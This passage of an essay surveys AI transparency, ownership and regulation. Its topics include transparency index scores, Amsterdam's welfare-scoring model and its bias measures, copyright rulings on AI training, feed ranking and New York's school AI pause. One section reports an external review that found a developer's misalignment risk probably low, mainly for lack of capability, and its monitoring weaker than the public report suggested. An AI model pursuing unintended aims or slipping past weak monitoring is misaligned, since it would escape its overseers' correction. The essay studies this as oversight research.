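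Nobody can read a large language model the way they can read those four rules, so arguments about the transparency of generative tools are mostly about what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic measure of this. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

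The researchers defined 100 items that a company could disclose about its main model and how that model is built, distributed and used. The items include the sources of the training data and the energy used in training. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and scored six companies without reports using public information. Companies had a chance to respond to their scores. The 13 companies averaged 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

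The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Some of that movement comes from changes in the method and in the set of companies scored. In 2024, companies could earn points by publishing new information in the reports they submitted. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the criteria first changed in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers made several items harder to satisfy. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was far above its 2023 level.

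All 13 companies build generative models, yet their scores differ by as much as 81 points. A customer who knows only that a product is generative can't tell whether its maker discloses as much as IBM or as little as xAI. Whether people can download the model isn't a reliable guide either. Among companies with downloadable models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

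A high transparency score is not evidence that a model is harmless. A company could earn points by stating that it had trained on artists' work without paying them, and the artists would still have a complaint, though they would know which company to sue. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose the least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. These gaps make it especially hard to judge tools by context and scale.

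### Reviewers who see more than the public

Companies can also publish a lot and leave out the most important part. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's reviewers read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one.

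Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who read the whole public version could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

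Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither. The reviewers described it as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the report. When METR got much more access for a later project, less of the evidence reached the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. One of those conclusions, given in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

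This resembles a financial audit, in which shareholders see the auditor's opinion but few of the documents behind it. The arrangement is often reasonable. A bank that published every rule in its fraud detector would help thieves, and a regulator can test the detector without publishing the rules. But readers then have to trust the reviewer, and they have less reason to if the company can block an unfavorable review.

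When a company won't give even an independent reviewer basic facts about an important product, customers should worry more about the refusal than about whether the product is generative, although secrecy doesn't prove that a tool is bad.

### What the European Union requires

As of December 2026, EU law requires companies to be open about some uses of AI, under Article 50 of the AI Act. These duties took effect on August 2:

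- Companies must tell people that they are interacting with AI unless it is obvious, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains.
- Providers of tools that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that tools already on the market in August had until December 2 to comply, so the duty now covers old and new tools alike.
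- People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.
- Organizations that use AI to read emotions or sort people by biometric traits must inform the people concerned. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* lists these analytical uses alongside synthetic content and deepfakes.

Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing. The European Commission has published guidelines, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the code of practice for marking AI content as voluntary.

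These rules mainly ensure that people know AI is involved. The Act's stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare or a job, were also due to take effect in August 2026, but Goodwin reports that a July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. So a company that generates a picture of a politician must already mark it as artificial, while an agency that scores welfare applicants doesn't yet have to meet the stricter requirements.

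### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to do much of this voluntarily. The city used its Smart Check model to score welfare applications and choose which ones to investigate. It designed the model after several Dutch scandals over similar software, and wanted to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with real problems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes what happened.

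The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends. It works roughly like this:

score = starting value + points for assets + points for past benefits + …

The model used 15 characteristics, and staff could look up how much each one had raised or lowered an applicant's score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with details such as postal codes that could stand in for ethnicity. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

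Objections from a council of welfare recipients and advocates led the city to use fewer characteristics. In March 2022, however, the council asked the city to stop, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city tested the model on past applications, corrected it, and then tried it on live applications for a few months in 2023. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, based on the investigation and Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis.

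| Stage | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch applicants | women |
| First model, past applications | non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, past applications | about equal | men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch applicants | women, by 22% |

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and they did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This nearly eliminated the gap between the two groups on past applications, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

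Reading the model wouldn't have revealed these biases, because the 15 characteristics didn't include nationality or gender. The city found them by counting whom the model wrongly flagged.

Even then, the answer depended on what the city counted. Out of every 100 Dutch applicants, the first model flagged about 35, of whom 14 had done nothing to deserve it. Out of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged about 53, of whom 18 hadn't deserved it. A non-Dutch applicant was therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so by this measure the model was harder on the Dutch. A simple equation connects the two measures:

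share of group wrongly flagged = share of group flagged × share of those flags that are wrong

If a model makes any mistakes and flags one group more often than another, the groups can't be equal on both measures. The city chose to equalize the share of each group wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation is the harm applicants suffer. The choice is defensible, but it is a moral one that publishing the model couldn't settle. Northpointe and its critics had much the same disagreement over COMPAS.

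In the pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. One likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have reduced the number of flags by requiring a higher score. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications.

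The project team wanted about a year more to improve the model. But the team couldn't say with confidence that the system didn't discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

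Even Amsterdam, which was open about Smart Check, left outdated claims about it online. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases. It doesn't give the pilot's results. Reporters learned much more because the city gave them the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law kept it from sharing. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

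Amsterdam's openness allowed the city to discover within months that Smart Check was a bad tool, while the national childcare benefits model stayed in use for years. The same openness also showed that caseworkers had been wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often than others. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. It promised a report on their biases, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

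## Ownership: who controls a tool, its data and its profits

Amsterdam could give reporters its welfare model because the city owned it. A court that wanted to publish COMPAS would have needed to get past Northpointe's claim to a trade secret. Owners decide how much outsiders may see, but they also decide what a tool is for and who pays for it. Ownership therefore raises three questions:

1. Who sets the objective, meaning what the tool tries to find, predict or maximize?
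2. Whose data did the developers take, and on what terms?
3. Who gains from the tool, and who loses?

A tool can do well by one standard and badly by another. A company could train a tumor detector only on scans from patients who consented, design it to catch cancers early, and then charge more than poor hospitals can afford.

### When a better tool makes things worse

*AI Scams Are the Point*, a New Republic review of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*, argues that the book puts too much weight on whether AI works. It says that people also need to ask "who controls it and to what ends" to understand what AI will do to society. Narayanan and Kapoor blame much of the demand for bad AI on failing institutions, such as an overwhelmed hiring department that buys useless software. The review responds that police forces, border agencies and armies often buy AI because it does what they want,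 so proving that it is inaccurate won't change those buyers' minds.

The critic's examples include software that calculates how little Uber can pay its drivers. Suppose a driver would accept $9 for a trip. If the software can estimate this figure only to within $5, the company may have to offer $14 to be sure of getting a driver. If the software can estimate it to within $1, the company can offer $10. The more accurate estimate moves $4 from the driver to the company, so the driver is better off when the software is less accurate.

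This seems right, although the review is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who do discuss harm from face recognition that works well. Accuracy matters even when the owner means well, since a charity hospital with a bad tumor detector will miss tumors.

The critic also discusses the military history of AI. The US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine, an early neural network built in 1958, and the CIA used it to identify military targets from 1960 to 1964. The Perceptron sorted things into categories, so it was an analytical tool. Analytical AI clearly doesn't have a more innocent past than generative AI, though a technology's first owner doesn't determine whether its later uses are good.

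### A search engine for faces

Procreate's accusation that generative AI is "built on a foundation of theft" is about who controls the data. It is a reason to prefer analytical AI only if most analytical tools were built with honestly obtained data.

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of people from social networks and other websites without asking anyone. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, and pictures of the same person produce similar lists. When a police officer uploads a photograph of a stranger, the software returns the closest matches, with links to where they appeared. The tool is analytical because its output is a ranking.

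Regulators have repeatedly found this illegal. The French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't shown that it was complying. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said its database held more than 30 billion photographs. A British tribunal threw out a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator had no power over a company serving foreign police, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British data protection law did apply. Clearview argues that European law doesn't cover it because it has no offices or customers there, and collecting fines from such a company is difficult.

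Since February 2025, the EU has also banned AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. The rule concerns how a company gets its data and what it uses the data for.

In the American case, a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave the people in Clearview's database a claim to 23% of the company's value, a stake then estimated at about $52 million. They now gain if Clearview does well, but the settlement didn't make the company delete their photographs, so they have a financial interest in the company without control over how it uses their images.

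Clearview has good uses. US investigators once used it to find a man who had abused a child. They searched for his face, taken from images of the abuse, and Clearview returned a stranger's Instagram photograph with him in the background. People can reasonably think that this justifies a database they never agreed to join, but then they can't condemn image generators merely because artists didn't agree to the use of their work.

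Tumor detectors, the popular view's best example, also have this problem. ImageNet, which the New Republic critic describes as a large dataset "lifted from the web", made modern image recognition possible. For years, researchers building medical tools commonly started with a network trained on ImageNet and then adjusted it using scans. Many tumor detectors were therefore developed using photographs taken without asking their owners.

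The charge is accurate about many generative models and many analytical ones, though the grievances differ. An illustrator may lose work to an image generator, while a person in Clearview's database may no longer be able to walk past a camera without being recognized.

### Why the search tool lost and the chatbot won

American copyright law lets people copy protected work without permission if the copying is "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. Of two 2025 rulings that applied these factors, the one on a generative tool was more favorable to the developer than the one on an analytical tool.

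The analytical tool belonged to Ross Intelligence, a startup that wanted to compete with Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026) explains that Thomson Reuters wouldn't license its material to Ross, so Ross got training material from a contractor instead.

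*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how the contractor prepared the training data for Ross's software. Staff wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". They used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. It showed users only the opinions, which nobody owns, and generated no text.

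The trial judge ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. The Third Circuit agreed on September 29, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls the decision the first of its kind by a US appeals court. Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the court's opinion, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross had used a company's material to compete with that company. The opinion describes Ross's use as "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

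The generative tool was Claude, made by Anthropic. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It could have bought books, but preferred to avoid what its chief executive called "legal/practice/business slog". Later it bought millions of print books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

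Alsup ruled that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair. Anthropic had used them to build a system that produces new text, and the authors didn't claim that Claude had ever given users copies of their work. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because each scan replaced a paper copy. The pirated library was not fair, and Anthropic couldn't excuse it by pointing to the training, because it had kept those books even after deciding not to train on them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog about AI lawsuits, quotes a passage in which Alsup doubted that piracy could be excused even if a company used the copies for training and then deleted them immediately. He didn't have to decide that question.

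The table shows whether each factor favored fair use in the 2025 rulings. It draws on summaries from the law firm Sterne Kessler, IPWatchdog (2025), and Chauvet and Mottahed's *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models* (2025).

| Factor | Ross's training | Anthropic's training | Anthropic's pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | no | yes | no |
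| Nature of the original | yes | no | no |
| Amount copied | yes | yes | no |
| Effect on the market | no | yes | no |
| Fair use? | no | yes | no |

Ross lost because it was building a substitute for Westlaw, not because its tool was analytical. The results could easily have gone the other way if Ross had sold something Westlaw didn't, or if Claude had recited whole chapters of the authors' books.

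Judges also disagree about generative models. Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competition to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court called that a poor comparison, because one person with a chatbot can produce countless competing works. His objection seems right, since schoolchildren can't write at that volume. Meta still won because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of market harm, but Chhabria thought that many AI companies would lose against better-prepared plaintiffs.

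The Third Circuit stressed that Ross's tool was not generative, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues from the rights holders' side that the reasoning will carry over to those cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and argues that the judges misapplied "merger", the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be stated in only a few ways.

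### A settlement for some of the books

Anthropic settled the Bartz case for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that the company must destroy the pirated files and authors can still sue over what its models produce. Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released models had trained on the two pirated collections covered by the settlement. If so, Anthropic is paying for taking and keeping the books, not for training Claude on them.

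Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that rights holders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books. Each claimed book brings about $3,127 after lawyers' fees and costs. If a publisher still holds the rights, it usually takes half, leaving the author about $1,560 per book. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 eligible titles, stands to receive about $21 million. Half is more than most authors get from a sale, but many are angry that publishers share the money at all. Authors whose publishers never registered the copyright get nothing from the settlement, though they can still sue separately.

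Two law firms appealed in August over their exclusion from the fees. A class member also appealed, objecting to the treatment of unregistered books and the size of the payments. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website nevertheless said in November that the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of November 23.

None of this settles whether the training was fair in the ordinary sense. Suppose Anthropic bought a used copy of a novel for $4, scanned it and trained a model on it. That is lawful under Alsup's ruling, but none of the $4 goes to the novelist. The novelist can accept the ruling and still feel used, particularly since Anthropic emailed major publishers about licenses in 2024 and then let the conversations drop.

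Winning in court does not make an owner's position fair. Thomson Reuters used the same headnotes to train its own AI search tool. The editors who wrote them presumably had no more say in that than in Ross's copying, because an employer normally owns what its staff write. Ross had already shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, which left lawyers with one fewer company to choose from. Stricter copyright rules would help some creators, but they would also help companies that already own a great deal of material.

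### Feeds that rank for their owner

The first question, who sets the objective, is easiest to see in social media feeds. These are analytical systems, because they predict what each user will do with a post and rank the posts by score. Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. The score was roughly

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 74 × P(negative feedback) + …

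where P(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the post, and so on. Negative feedback includes asking to see fewer such posts.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a picture of a friend's dog and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The picture scores 0.1 + 0.0675, or about 0.17. An insult aimed at the other political party has a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of negative feedback. It scores 0.02 + 0.675 − 0.148, or about 0.55, so it ranks above the picture.

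Somebody at the company chose the weights that make a reply worth 27 likes. Machine learning doesn't require those weights, and the company could change them without touching the part of the system that makes predictions. The owner's interest is fairly clear, since a user who stays to argue sees more advertisements. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, nearly all of its revenue.

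Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Users rated posts chosen by the company's system and posts shown in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of those the system chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users said they didn't prefer the political posts the system chose. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but also fewer posts from the other side of politics. The same kind of analytical tool produced a noticeably different feed when given a different objective.

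Whether this changes people's politics is much less certain. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to time-ordered feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports the claim that the usual ranking serves the platforms' owners. They also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

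Juries have begun to consider what feeds do to children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their products and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. The companies said they would appeal. Lawyers had picked the Los Angeles case as a test for thousands of similar pending claims.

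The verdicts are weak evidence against ranking in particular, because the Los Angeles case also covered endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, and the New Mexico case was largely about sexual predators. The verdicts do show that a jury can hold a company responsible for how it designs a product, even when other people made all the content.

### A public model and a guarded one

Some developers have tried a different approach to ownership. In September 2025, the federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a generative language model. Public institutions set its objective, and anyone may use it for free, including commercially.

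Apertus's developers used only publicly available data and followed stricter rules than most companies do. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by early 2025, the developers removed its pages even from copies of the web made years earlier. They also filtered out some personal information. To stop Apertus from memorizing texts, they left about one token in 50 out of the training score. They always omitted the same tokens in a given passage, so the model was never trained on all the tokens it would need to reproduce the passage exactly.

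Developers may be able to respect websites' opt-outs without losing much performance. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without pages from sites that had opted out. The models trained without those pages had nearly the same general knowledge, but did worse in specialized fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing.

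But not opting out is different from agreeing. A poet may never have heard of robots.txt, or a fan may have posted the poems on a website that doesn't use it to block AI crawlers. Apertus was also well behind the best commercial models when it came out, and its larger version has 70 billion parameters, so running it takes expensive hardware. Because anyone can download it for free, including scammers, its Swiss developers can't control what people use it for.

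Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, took nearly the opposite approach to openness. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that turns Māori speech into text. It turned down a company that wanted to buy language data, and it doesn't make the recordings freely available.

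Te Hiku sees itself as the recordings' guardian rather than their owner. Its license is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and allows uses that benefit Māori people. New Zealand schools once punished children for speaking Māori, and those children's grandchildren don't want to pay a foreign technology company for access to the language. They have reason to worry, because OpenAI reported training Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of audio labeled as Māori. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked the people whose language it was.

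Te Hiku has also applied the same principles to its work on synthetic Māori voices, which are generative. It cared about who would control the recordings, whichever kind of tool they were used to build.

Under guardianship, somebody has to decide what benefits Māori people, and a speaker who disagrees with Te Hiku may have little recourse. Guardianship is also hard to extend to the whole internet, where no single broadcaster can speak for everyone who has posted there. Te Hiku relied on a community that trusted it and on a government grant of about NZ$13 million.

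### Governments as owners

Public ownership does not by itself prevent harm, though that grant and the Swiss model may suggest it is the answer. Governments ran the Dutch and Australian benefit systems, and the Israeli army runs Lavender. The New Republic critic adds that Michigan wrongly collected $21 million between 2013 and 2015 because of automated decisions. If anything, a bad government owner is more frightening than a bad advertising company, because it can tax, jail or bomb people.

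Public ownership only partly determines who controls a tool. A welfare agency formally belongs to the public, but its objective may be to save money, and the voters who gain from the savings far outnumber the people wrongly accused. Governments also rent tools whose owners keep control. For example, American courts use COMPAS, and police forces are Clearview's main customers.

A tool that a government imposes on people needs much stronger checks than one it offers them, whoever owns the tool. Nobody has to use Apertus, but Dutch parents couldn't decline to be scored.

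One advantage of public ownership is that courts and parliaments can eventually hold the owner to account. The Dutch government resigned and Australia paid compensation, while European regulators are still trying to make Clearview comply. But this took years in both countries, and by then people had already been harmed.

Whether the people affected can change a tool's objective or stop the tool seems to matter more than whether its ownership is public or private. Te Hiku's speakers could have refused to record anything. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients could only advise, and after it asked the city to drop Smart Check, the city continued with it for another 20 months.

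## When a rule may still use the word "generative"

Parents in New York City had more success than Amsterdam's welfare recipients. They petitioned for a pause on AI in schools, and in September 2026 the city stopped nearly 600,000 children from using generative AI at school. The word "generative" helped because it is short enough for a petition, a teacher can usually recognize a chatbot at a glance, and a company that sells one can't easily argue that its product is exempt.

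A category too crude for judging a single tool may still be a good basis for a rule, as age is for deciding who may drive. Whether it is depends on how well the alternatives would work and how much harm the rule's mistakes would do.

### Four differences that matter to regulators

Wang and Barocas, writing with Andrew Selbst and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, think regulators do need to distinguish predictive from generative AI. But their reasons mostly count against writing rules for generative AI as a whole.

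One difference is generality. Predictive tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants all help somebody make a decision about a person, so regulators can write common rules for them, such as a right to an explanation and protection from discrimination. Generative tools produce children's stories, contracts and computer code, which raise quite different concerns. About all these tools share is technical, such as the size of the model, so a rule for all of them tends to cover a great deal and require very little. (The contrast is a bit too neat. Storm forecasts are predictive too, and nobody needs a right to appeal against one.)

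Generative models are also harder to evaluate. Many AI laws rely on audits, which are designed for tools with a known task. A general model's test results may reveal little about a product that another company later builds on it. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and Barocas object that such a test leaves out the users and organizations that shape the harm.

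Generative AI also raises legal problems that predictive AI mostly didn't, including libelous chatbot output, fraud with cloned voices and help with making biological weapons. Each belongs to a separate body of law with its own experts, and expertise in copyright law doesn't give a lawyer special insight into pathogens.

The last difference is the supply chain. The developer of a predictive tool often works closely with the customer and knows what the tool is for. With a generative tool, one company may train the model, a second adapt it to legal documents, a third build it into an app and a fourth offer the app to clients. Courts are reluctant to hold a company responsible for harm it couldn't foresee, which is why telephone makers aren't held responsible for crimes people plan by phone. Courts can also struggle to work out which company caused a fault, because adapting a model changes it.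 Wang and Barocas don't think this excuses the original developers, who are few and powerful.

### When a rule can name a technology

Their main advice is to regulate what people use AI for and how it affects others. Rules about technique go out of date, and companies can avoid them by switching techniques. Such rules also cover the wrong tools. For example, a limit on computing power could cover a harmless climate model and miss a program that spreads lies but needs little computing power.

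Wang and Barocas allow exceptions if three conditions hold:

- A rule about uses or effects is demonstrably impractical.
- The harm is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology itself.
- The rule would do more good than harm.

Nuclear power meets these conditions, since fining a company after a meltdown comes too late to prevent the harm. Wang and Barocas suggest that fake sexual images of real people may meet them too. Anyone can make such an image in moments, and removing it afterward is hard, so a law could require image generators to have filters that block these images. They also mention face recognition, an analytical technology that some American cities have banned public agencies from using. The conditions therefore don't favor either generative or analytical tools.

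They add that regulators should look at every step that leads to a harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs an idea, a pathogen's genetic data, materials, a laboratory and the skill to grow and spread the result. A chatbot could make the early steps easier, but the attacker would still need the materials. Checking who orders them works equally well whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook. It would work less well if someone used AI to find a way to make a weapon from materials that nobody checks.

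### New York's one-year pause

New York's moratorium runs for the 2026–27 school year and covers children from preschool through eighth grade. NYC Public Schools defines generative AI as AI that creates "new text, images, audio, or other content" when a user asks for it, and says its limits on students apply only to this kind. The policy exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities, such as software that lets a student type by tracking their eye movements. Children learning English can keep the translation tools they need.

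High schools may use generative AI for career training and in five pilot programs, with at most 50,000 students. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that none of the five was a chatbot. But Gould (2026) reports in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that some include chatbots.

The same policy has a separate rule for staff, based on how AI is used. Teachers may plan lessons with AI, but they may not use AI of any kind for grading, monitoring behavior or deciding which students move up a grade. This rule covers some of the most worrying analytical tools without mentioning technique. Hidalgo (2026) points out in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* that the moratorium doesn't affect algorithms used outside schools in benefits, housing, policing or hiring.

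The definition almost immediately proved hard to apply to Amira, a reading tutor that 222 of the city's schools use. Amira's job is analytical. Chalkbeat's *Newark Public Schools adopts AI literacy screener* (2025) explains that it listens to a child read aloud and notes pauses and hesitations to find strengths and weaknesses. Amira Learning's leaflet *Amira Data Privacy* says that student sessions never use a public language model, which leaves open whether they use a private one. The city nevertheless announced that it would switch off Amira's AI. Either Amira has a generative part that children use, or the city has gone beyond its own definition. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained*, the company has asked the city what the policy means for its product.

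The parents' complaints about Amira would be the same whether or not it was generative. Their petition, Action Network's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, objects that Amira collects recordings of children's voices and that parents can't find out how the company uses them. A city council member said that dozens of parents had complained about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. These parents object to a program taking children's data and replacing their teachers, and a program that only produced scores could do both.

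The city's reasons for the pause are better than its definition. Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, argue that young children learn by struggling with hard problems, and that a machine that supplies the answer removes that struggle. Mamdani said he had seen no study showing that AI benefits younger students, apart from research paid for by companies that would profit. He compared AI to a stove, which a 16-year-old can learn to use and a six-year-old shouldn't touch. The city plans to spend the year collecting evidence, and an advisory group will report in April 2027.

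New York had also proposed a rule based on use, in a "traffic light" guide published in March 2026. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that the guide put nearly all student use under yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. The city paused the guide after a backlash, and Samuels admitted that it had "missed the mark". Officials had little data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using, so they could hardly have assessed every use by September.

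Critics also doubt that the ban is workable. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told K-12 Dive that removing AI from school software is like removing added sugar from food, because it is everywhere. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), the Stanford education professor Victor Lee points out that the predictive text in a messaging app now sometimes comes from a generative model. Los Angeles, which announced its own moratorium on the same day as New York, told students not to interact with the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, but children can't help seeing them. Vendors can also add AI to an approved program through a software update. But Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that nobody should try to ban AI because it is in everything.

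Clancy seems right about that. A school that removes chatbots and essay writers has achieved most of what the city wants, even if some predictive text gets through.

The pause is defensible for a year under Wang and Barocas's conditions. A rule about use was impractical by September, but probably won't always be. The harm is plausible, but there is little evidence on how severe it is, and a lack of proven benefits doesn't prove harm. The pause sacrifices fairly little because it is short and has exceptions, although Richard Buery of the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York charity, objects that teachers were already using AI to get students faster feedback.

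The word "generative" would be harder to defend in a permanent rule. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former math teacher, recalled that years before ChatGPT existed, Photomath could solve a photographed math problem and show every step. A child who copies those steps skips the effort of solving the problem, whether the software composed them or looked them up. A permanent rule could bar students from using software that does an assignment for them, and it could limit the recording of children's voices separately.

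### A prize for human writing

In 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), which has given the Nebula Awards since 1965, changed the awards' rule on AI twice in a day. The first version, in SFWA's *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025), excluded works "wholly written" with large language models. Authors who had used a model in any other way had to disclose it, and voters could decide whether they minded. After members protested, SFWA's president announced a new version, set out in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025). It excludes works that a language model wrote "either wholly or partially" and disqualifies any work whose author used one "at any point during the writing process". The board apologized three days later for the distress it had caused.

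*SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage* (Sanford, 2025) gives the best reasons for the stricter version. An author could have changed a few words in a story written by a model and still qualified, because the model hadn't "wholly" written it. The final ballot also has limited places, so each story written partly by a model would displace one by a person, and labelling it for voters wouldn't prevent that. SFWA's members also have a grievance about training data. In SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026), Ristau wrote that "our work is being stolen, plagiarized, and degraded".

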